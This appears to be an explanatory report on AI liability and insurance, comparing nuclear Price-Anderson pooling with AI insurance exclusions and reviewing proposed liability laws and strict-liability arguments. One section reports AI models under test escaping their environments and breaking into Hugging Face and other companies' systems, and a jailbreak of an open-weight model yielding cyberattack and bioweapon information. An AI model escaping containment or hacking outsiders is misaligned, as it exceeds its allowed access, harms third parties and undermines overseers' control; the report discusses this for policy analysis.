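Holding doctors liable works best for errors they can catch, such as a dose that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. It does little to prevent errors that only the developer can find, such as a model's failure to detect a rare tumour that no radiologist can see. Liability for those errors would mainly discourage doctors from using the tool. As AI systems detect more that doctors cannot check, only developers will be able to prevent a growing share of avoidable errors.

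## Nuclear power and AI insurance: what happens when insurers will not carry the risk

Texas could require oil companies to post bonds because other companies were willing to sell them. In the 1950s, American utilities mostly refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which nobody offered. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires plant owners to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a cap. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to ordinary business policies. No scheme like Price-Anderson replaces any cover lost this way, and the specialist AI policies on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium losses.

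### Why reactor suppliers wanted a limit

A company that sold reactors faced much the same choice as DuPont with implants. It could earn money from only a few sales, while an accident at one plant could cost it everything it owned, including businesses unrelated to nuclear power. A judgment-proof utility like the one in Shavell's example might have built a plant anyway, but it would have needed a reactor from a supplier with much more to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the general view from the beginning was that both utilities and suppliers needed a limit on their liability. The industry stood to gain from such a limit, and nobody can know how many plants it would have built without the Act.

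The Act protects suppliers by making the plant's owner responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so its liability is close to strict. The money comes from several layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million per site |
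| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Before Congress added the shared payments in 1975, the government provided coverage beyond the private insurance. Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

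Sharing the cost weakens the link between how safely an owner runs its reactors and how much it pays, much as the flat tax behind the vaccine fund does. If an accident caused $10 billion of harm, the insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would contribute $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The damaged reactor's owner would pay about 1 percent of the harm for that reactor and would also lose the plant. The other owners would pay the same amount per reactor, so they have a reason to care about each other's safety.

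### What the cap is worth

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because it saves owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might produce more slowly or not at all. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. By contrast, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has reportedly caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

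A simple estimate of the subsidy is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the damage above the cap. If such an accident causes $90 billion of damage and the cap is $16 billion, $74 billion is uncovered. The chance is much harder to estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a 1981 study which found that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

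If one in 100 of these accidents caused $90 billion of damage, the cap would be worth $1.85 million a year per reactor using the insurers' figure and $37,000 using the government's. If one in ten did, both values would be ten times as large. Estimates of the subsidy could therefore differ 500-fold even if they assumed the same cap and the same amount of damage.

Abolishing the cap would make owners pay much less than this calculation suggests, unless they also had to insure the full amount, because an owner with $10 billion in assets could not pay for $90 billion of damage on its own.

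### Whether insurers made nuclear plants safer

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those that do badly. Its ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with the industry's own safety index. A 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate of core damage had been more accurate than the government's. Insurers therefore seem to have measured the risk fairly well, even though they had very few claims to learn from. This does not show that they reduced it, and plant owners already had this kind of insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

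After that accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practices among them. The industry also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, meaning that its customers own it. The insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute has real power over its members and once forced out the chief executive of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the NRC.

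*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this system raised safety substantially, and suggests that mutuals do this better than investor-owned insurers. That is plausible, but the two nuclear insurers also cover different losses. The mutual pays for damage to its members' own plants, which they would want to prevent even if nobody could sue them. The government also regulated nuclear power more strictly after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

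### The exclusions for generative AI

American businesses usually buy a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims for injuries and property damage. Much of the industry uses standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to a company's products and completed work.

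Verisk defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This clearly includes chatbots and coding agents, but it is less clear whether it includes a system that only marks possible tumours on a scan.

An insurer could refuse a claim even when the link between the AI and the injury is slight. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate, which then contributes to an accident. The insurer Berkley has written a still broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Carrier Management reports that it applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a customer's failure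 to spot AI content from someone else.

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in filings with state regulators up to July 31, 2026, with 2,369 in force. The records count filings rather than policies, and one insurer can file in dozens of states. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count, but also reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed exclusions by April. An insurer that has filed an exclusion can still leave it out of a particular policy. The Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusion forms said in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them.

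A think-tank report in September found that most insurers' policy wording did not mention AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), and that may still be the case. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so a business whose policy does not mention AI may still be covered, though perhaps only after a dispute.

These figures do not show whether losing cover led any business to stop using AI or use it differently. Many businesses may not know they have lost cover, and so have no reason to react. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk data to insurers, says that most businesses have not bought AI policies and that many have lost cover anyway (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). In a 2026 industry survey, 38 percent of contractors reported that AI had a measurable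 effect on their business, up from 17 percent the year before. A large withdrawal from AI is therefore unlikely in construction, although some firms may have held back.

The Verisk vice president argues that exclusions can also keep insurance available, because an insurer that could not exclude AI might refuse to cover the customer at all. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Price-Anderson cover applies instead. Rosanes reports that no insurer in the "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee rates and wording, offers a replacement for excluded AI cover. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general policies.

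### Specialist policies and developers' own cover

By late 2025, businesses could still buy some AI cover from start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and from large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. Some developers, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, also take on part of their business customers' risk by promising to defend them against certain copyright claims.

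Developers have mostly relied on ordinary policies for technology errors, general liability and cyberattacks. In 2025 brokers generally expected these to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations, though the new exclusions may change that. Even before the new exclusions, the policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any single claim, so developers had little insurance against a catastrophe.

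The largest companies can insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own that covers only them. Google and Microsoft both have one. A captive can buy cover from outside insurers for part of the risk, but the parent bears whatever the captive keeps. Using a captive may be a sensible way to save money, but it adds little to what victims can collect, and the company doesn't have to convince an independent insurer that its AI is safe.

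*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller developers could go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to persuade investors to provide more money, but those judgments date from 2025, and both companies have grown quickly since.

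### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, as the right to sue did for aircraft owners, but an insurer can counteract this by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces total harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks. Insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse.

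Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but would probably benefit if more developers bought insurance. He first asks whether companies take too little care without insurance, since insurers would otherwise have nothing to correct. He finds little evidence of this for ordinary AI errors, because customers notice unreliable products and switch. For catastrophes, he finds several reasons to expect too little care: developers are racing for market share, their rivals can copy their safety research, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all.

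He then asks when insurers manage to improve safety. Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| A few large customers that an insurer can study closely | Yes |
| Possible losses too large for the insurer to wait and learn from claims | Yes, if the policy covers catastrophes |
| Clear and preferably strict liability | No |
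| A risk that changes slowly | No |
| Harm that does not depend on criminals | Only partly |
| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, with few competitors | Not for catastrophes |

Clear liability matters because an insurer can reduce its payments either by helping customers prevent accidents or by helping them avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging information out of court. Strict liability makes avoiding blame less useful. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer for all developers might then prefer low safety standards, because a higher standard would make more of its customers negligent.

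Competition among insurers can discourage them from paying for safety research. If one insurer funds research that makes a developer less risky, a rival can offer that developer a lower premium without having paid for it. A monopoly insurer keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to fund the research.

Trout concludes that insurers will not do much about AI catastrophes unless the law requires developers to buy cover. He opposes requiring many companies to carry about $100 million each, because insurers would compete for the business and put little effort into each customer. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion each, for catastrophes only. Developers could not use captives (subsidiaries that insure their parent company) or accept policies that exclude infrastructure failures or biological weapons. They would probably have to form a mutual,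 an insurer they own jointly, or the government could make insurers form a pool.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of such cover, at annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payment, and doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site with one reactor.

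Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because cyber insurers have struggled to make similar distinctions. Trout accepts that premiums might depend mostly on a company's size and industry. In Shavell's terms, such premiums would affect the level of activity more than the level of care. A developer would pay more for serving more customers in risky industries, but would save nothing by testing its model better. An insurer could still refuse to cover a company that lacked particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require stronger login security.

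### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A nuclear plant stays in one place, does one job and cannot operate without a licence. The NRC can demand proof of insurance before it grants one, and the insurer can send engineers to inspect the reactor. The United States does not license AI models, so regulators have no similar opportunity to check a developer's insurance. An insurer could inspect the few companies that train frontier models, but not every business that uses them. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, neither the insurer nor the developer can control the copies.

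Pooling is also riskier for AI. After an accident at one reactor, the owners of the others can usually still pay. But every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so thousands of customers could suffer losses at once, and competing models may share those flaws. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to provide the $15 billion that nuclear owners would share, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor.

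Insurers would have less information for estimating losses from AI than for estimating losses from nuclear accidents. They have priced some rare risks well once they recognized them, including nuclear accidents. They did badly with risks they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks, after which the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Experts have already described many possible AI catastrophes, which would give insurers a starting point, but there is little agreement on how likely these are.

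The Price-Anderson Act also shows how a size threshold can leave a gap. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared payments. As of early 2025, a proposed 462-megawatt plant would have needed at most $74 million of insurance because each of its six reactors had a capacity of only 77 megawatts. The government would have covered further damage up to a total of $560 million. An AI insurance rule that applied only to models above a certain size could similarly exempt a company running many smaller ones.

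The original argument for capping nuclear liability does not currently apply to AI. Utilities refused to build reactors without protection, whereas AI developers have released their models without any general limit on liability. A cap on its own would mostly relieve them of a risk they have already accepted. The case for a cap would be stronger if Congress also made developers strictly liable for catastrophes and required them to carry insurance, because insurers are more likely to offer coverage when they know the most they could have to pay.

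## Frontier models and AI agents: proposed liability and where capabilities might move

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and American law gives a company in its position no sure way to recover its losses. Several bills in Congress would make developers pay for such intrusions. If they pass, developers may build better safeguards. Risky capabilities could also move to open-weight models, foreign companies or small deployers, or developers could keep them for internal use. There is little sign so far that liability has caused such moves. The July incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

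### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

OpenAI had reduced some of the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the models escaped their test environment on July 9 and breached Hugging Face two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and that the research model carried out most of it. No employee had told the models to attack anyone, and OpenAI says they were trying to complete their cybersecurity tests.

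Other developers have had similar incidents. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models breached three companies' systems from April onwards, and that a Meta model hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed an outside evaluator, which it said had given the model internet access by mistake. OpenAI said, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, that in a separate incident it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted material online (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). By the end of September, senators were also discussing intrusions into American and Australian government systems.

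Hugging Face, the best-known victim, will probably not test the law in court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to sue and praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. But more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.

### Why outsiders have the weakest claims

A company that someone else's AI agent breaks into cannot protect itself as the agent's buyer can, by negotiating a warranty, limiting what the agent may do, or choosing another supplier. It is in the position of Shavell's pedestrian, so the developer has little commercial reason to protect it. Liability is therefore most needed here, but each of the main legal claims fits the company's case badly.

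The obvious law for hacks by AI agents is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, which also allows some civil suits. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not look to this law, as it stands, for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. His argument gets stronger with each incident, but a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in.

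No court has decided whose intent counts when a program acts without instructions. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same Act against Perplexity, whose agents entered Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling is little guide to cases where a model escapes from a test. Ballard Spahr is more worried than Bailey. It warns that a recent executive order on enforcement may expose companies to criminal and civil cases if they test agents with reduced safeguards.

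A victim's lawyers would probably rely on negligence, because it does not require intent. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Foreseeability is getting easier to prove as incidents accumulate. The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because American courts generally do not let plaintiffs who had no prior relationship with the defendant recover purely financial losses through negligence. A hacked company may have only such losses, such as millions spent on investigators and revenue from lost customers, with no injuries or broken equipment.

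In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that courts could make themselves. He argues that courts should allow negligence claims for economic or emotional harm when a model does something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could reach a jury without first finding the mistake in the developer's training or testing. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining its software.

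Product liability has a different gap because it covers goods that a company supplies to others, and OpenAI had not supplied its research model to anyone. Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the activities that product liability covers poorly.

Proving who caused the harm was not a problem in this case because OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Many legal scholars treat such proof as the central difficulty with AI, but *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticizes the widespread assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. That criticism seems right for break-ins, which leave records, but less convincing for a slow harm such as bad advice, where the victim might have made the same mistake anyway.

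### What the new laws and bills would change

The laws and bills differ most in whether a victim must prove that the company was careless:

| Rule | Status | Who may have to pay | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 | The manufacturer, or its importer or representative in the EU | A defect that caused the harm |
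| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | A provider or user at fault | Fault, after which a court could presume that it led to the AI's output |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever existing law requires |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Introduced in 2025 | Developers and deployers | For a developer, a lack of reasonable care that caused the harm |
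| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Introduced in 2026 | Operators and developers of agents | For a developer, a lack of reasonable safeguards, and that it knew or should have known the agent could hack |

The EU's new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

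The withdrawn directive would have helped companies as well as individuals. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent hacks a European company, the company must therefore rely on ordinary national law.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame, and the victim must still prove negligence or another existing claim. After an escape like the one in July, the law would stop a developer from blaming the model but would not establish that the developer's test was careless.

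The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle whether AI is a product. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would discourage companies from rushing systems to market. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so states could probably keep stronger protections. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is weaker than it would be against a strict liability law, because the bill makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

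Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to the recent break-ins. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would amend the hacking statute to cover people who run agents as well as those who build them. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill sets a lower bar for holding developers liable. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which would probably make companies more cautious than damages alone would, just as FOSTA made websites more cautious.

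Two draft bills in Congress focus on AI developers' liability to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released in draft in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

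The RISE Act would give developers immunity for errors that occur while a professional is using AI to serve a client. It would do little for a company in OpenAI's position, because it doesn't cover break-ins by a model that nobody outside the company was using.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most detailed argument for holding developers liable for harm even when they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, activities for which people are already liable whatever precautions they took. Everyday chatbot use is too common to meet the courts' usual test for this kind of liability, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a court that considered training instead of use could decide differently. Such a ruling would still extend the law considerably, because courts have not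 treated software development as abnormally dangerous.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award large punitive damages. Proving negligence is a problem because courts cannot easily judge some precautions, such as another six months of research into controlling a model. Under strict liability, the developer has to decide for itself whether such precautions are worth the cost.

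For catastrophes, Weil makes a more unusual proposal. Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so he would make developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where they ran the same kind of risk but happened to cause less harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a framework that combines these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

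The required damages can be very large. Take a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million break-in and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If courts can charge for it only when the break-in happens, they have to add

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

to the $10 million in ordinary damages. The developer then expects to pay $100 million for the catastrophic risk, which is what it would pay if victims could collect after the disaster.

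This works only if the break-in and the catastrophe have a common cause. Otherwise, a developer might avoid the award with a simple network restriction that prevents the break-in but leaves the larger risk in place. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts might disagree widely, as they did over reactor accidents. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages, but the award in this example is a thousand times the compensatory damages. Weil's scheme would therefore need new legislation, and perhaps a change in constitutional law.

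Others have made similar proposals. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* for applying the rule for exceptionally dangerous activities to large models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked the European Commission for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, which criticizes such proposals. In September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). He told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the summer's incidents would make them read like a criminal confession.

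### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability for a trillion-dollar disaster gives a company worth $100 billion only a tenth of the intended incentive, because it cannot pay the rest. The earlier, smaller awards Weil proposes would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a start-up could not pay $10 billion either. His scheme therefore depends on its insurance requirement, and insurers currently offer far less cover than it would need.

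Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers cannot charge for some of the benefits their models provide. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker, but it can also help thousands of companies repair their systems, including many that never pay the developer. Under negligence, a court can weigh those repairs when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable. This is a good reason to be careful about strict liability when customers misuse a model. The objection is weaker when a model escapes during a test, because stronger containment would have protected Hugging Face without depriving anyone of a useful product.

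Liability can also make developers reluctant to look for dangers. An internal report that a model tends to break out of its test environment is useful to engineers, but a victim's lawyer could also use it to show that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan calls this effect of tort liability perverse, because society relies on developers to discover most new risks. Strict liability removes part of the problem, since a company pays whether or not it knew of the danger. But the company can still save money if nobody discovers that its model caused the harm.

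OpenAI's openness about what happened in July was therefore useful, and larger damages might have made it less likely. Ohm told the Senate that no law requires AI companies to report that someone has hacked or misused their most advanced models. A duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealing them, would make liability work better. Ramakrishnan goes further and concludes that regulators or independent experts must check developers' work before harm occurs.

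Regulation would also make negligence easier to apply. According to Lawfare, courts treat breaking a safety law as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, and give considerable weight to industry standards. In September 2026, AI executives signed a White House commitment to audits and controls, which President Trump called "morally binding". If a company ignored that commitment, a plaintiff could use it against the company in court.

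### When making the developer liable reduces spending on safety

A developer facing new liability has more reason to prevent accidents, but less profit to protect. Tsoy works out when each effect is larger, in an extension of the model in which one developer sells access to several competing companies. Prices are on a scale where 1 is the most that any customer would pay. Let a be the cost per unit that no amount of safety training can remove, including unavoidable accidents, w the cost of running the model, and b the accident costs that training can reduce. Without liability for the developer, total investment in safety rises with

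(1 − a − w)b

The first part reflects how profitable the business is, and the second how much safety training can save. When the developer becomes liable, it bears an additional unavoidable cost a′ and an additional avoidable cost b′. Investment then depends on

(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′)

If a + w is 0.4 and b is 0.01, the original value is 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006. Liability that adds 0.01 of avoidable cost and 0.1 of unavoidable cost raises it to 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, so investment increases. If the added unavoidable cost is 0.4, the value falls to 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. Preventing accidents is then worth less to the companies than before, because they sell much less and each sale brings in very little.

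Liability therefore increases safety spending when developers can prevent most of the harm they pay for. If they were liable for break-ins by models they were testing, they could avoid most of the cost by containing those models better. They could not avoid most of the cost of a rule that charged them for every suicide following a chatbot conversation, including those the chatbot had nothing to do with.

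Adding liability also differs from shifting existing liability between companies. Tsoy finds that if a law only shifts part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer charges higher fees, and investment and profits stay the same. This result depends on both sides being able to bargain and pay. It would not hold if a deployer were bankrupt, because the developer would then have to pay damages that neither company paid before. In the model, safety spending and accidents could also both fall if people use AI less.

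### Open-weight models

Liability can reduce total harm even if some users move to a more dangerous supplier. For example, if liability leads the main developers to cut the harm from each use by 40 percent, while 20 percent of use moves elsewhere, the main developers then cause 48 percent of the original harm (0.8 × 0.6). Total harm falls as long as the new suppliers cause less than 2.6 times as much harm per use as the main developers originally did. If only 5 percent of use moves, that threshold rises to 8.6 times. But the people most eager to move may be those who want to do the most damage, so a small share of users could account for a large share of the risk.

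The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. This delay gives companies time to use stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable open one, but it does not protect anyone from capabilities that are already widespread. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Users of open-weight models can also remove the safeguards altogether.

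Laws and proposals differ in how they treat open-weight models. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a volunteer but might not protect a company that publishes a model to attract paying customers. Anyone who builds a commercial product on an exempt model is responsible for its defects. AB 316 has no such exemption, and it covers people who modify a model as well as its original developer. Open-weight developers would find it hard to meet the "reasonable safeguards" test in the Hawley-Murphy bill if a court required safeguards to survive attempts to remove them. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, has recommended strict liability for malicious uses of open-weight models.

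A company that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover liability claims. It would probably stop publishing its most capable models, just as polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. American users could then turn to Chinese models whose developers are harder to sue. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open-weight models are more likely to weaken them.

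In Tsoy's model, the option of using an open-weight model reduces the fee a developer can charge without changing how much the developer invests in safety. But a company that switches to the open model usually ends up with a less safe system, because it no longer benefits from the developer's safety work. That result concerns ordinary errors and assumes that the open model's publisher has done no extra safety training.

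The Hugging Face incident is a small example of demand moving away from guarded models. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face could not use American commercial models to analyse the attack on it, because it would have had to give them large amounts of real attack material, and safeguards meant to stop hackers got in the way. Nothing suggests that liability was the reason for those safeguards, but liability that covered only harmful answers would encourage more of them. Character.AI has also switched from its own models to open-weight ones, though its high computing costs are enough to explain the switch.

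### Foreign developers

At the September hearing, most Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China than about liability. Senator Joni Ernst accepted that AI brings fears as well as benefits but said the country must keep innovating. Falling behind could mean that American developers move abroad or that customers switch to foreign developers, and these possibilities need separate answers.

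Moving abroad would do little to protect a leading developer from American liability. Courts generally apply the law of the place where the harm occurs, so a company that trained its models in another country would still be liable under American law if it sold them to Americans or broke into American systems. It would also have customers, offices and bank accounts in the United States, so a victim could collect damages there. The escort sites that left after FOSTA had few such ties. No leading American developer appears to have moved its headquarters or training abroad to avoid lawsuits.

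Customers can switch to a foreign developer more easily. A Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a judgment from a California court, and might offer a lower price because it expects to pay no damages. That offer would appeal most to customers who do not need a supplier they can sue. A bank that used the same model would still be liable for its own negligence, and would have to pay any damages alone.

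The EU directive reduces the foreign supplier's advantage by making an importer or European representative liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU. This works for a robot or a packaged program, which someone has to bring to market, but less well when a user downloads a model directly from a foreign website.

Liability could slow American developers, but the size of the effect depends on what it would cost them relative to their other expenses. Nobody seems to have estimated this for a strict liability law. Leading developers already spend many billions of dollars on computing, so ordinary claims are unlikely to decide who leads. Liability for catastrophes could be far more expensive, particularly with large punitive damages. Chinese developers would not face a matching cost unless their own government imposed one, so the competition argument is stronger against Weil's full scheme than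 against the reasonable-care bills.

### Small deployers

A small company that rents a frontier model gets the same capabilities as a large one, so no technical gap limits this route. The main difference is how much a victim can collect. If an agent run by a two-person firm shuts down a hospital's computers, the firm will probably go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage.

Independent Tribune notes that victims may sue several companies over one break-in, and that these companies may then sue each other, much as a shop can sue the manufacturer of a faulty product it sold. Being able to sue several companies protects victims only if at least one of them has broken a legal duty and has money to pay. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the systems should bear a share when their choices add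 to the harm.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover both developers and deployers, but under different tests. A deployer that gave an agent broad access without understanding what it could do might escape liability because it did not know the agent would cause damage. The developer would have to show reasonable safeguards. This difference puts pressure on the developer, which is sensible because the developer knows more about the model and can usually pay more. But it could also reward deployers for not finding out what their agents can do.

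Nobody appears to have measured whether large companies are passing risky AI work to small ones, as Ringleb and Wiggins thought manufacturers did with toxic chemicals. Such a shift would be hard to detect because start-ups build on large developers' models for many ordinary reasons, and new industries usually contain many small firms.

### Delays that had other causes

In the best-known cases where companies delayed or withheld AI products, they cited regulation. In June 2024 Apple postponed its main AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that handles images as well as text from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Both companies went ahead in the United States, where juries can award much larger damages, which suggests that fear of lawsuits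 was not their main reason for holding back in the EU.

Regulation and liability also produce different kinds of delay. A regulator can prevent a release until a company meets a particular requirement, so the delay has an identifiable cause and often an end. Liability leaves the decision to the company, which may postpone a release for more testing, remove one feature or go ahead and accept the risk. Outsiders seldom learn which lawsuits a company feared, so liability may have caused more delays than are publicly known.

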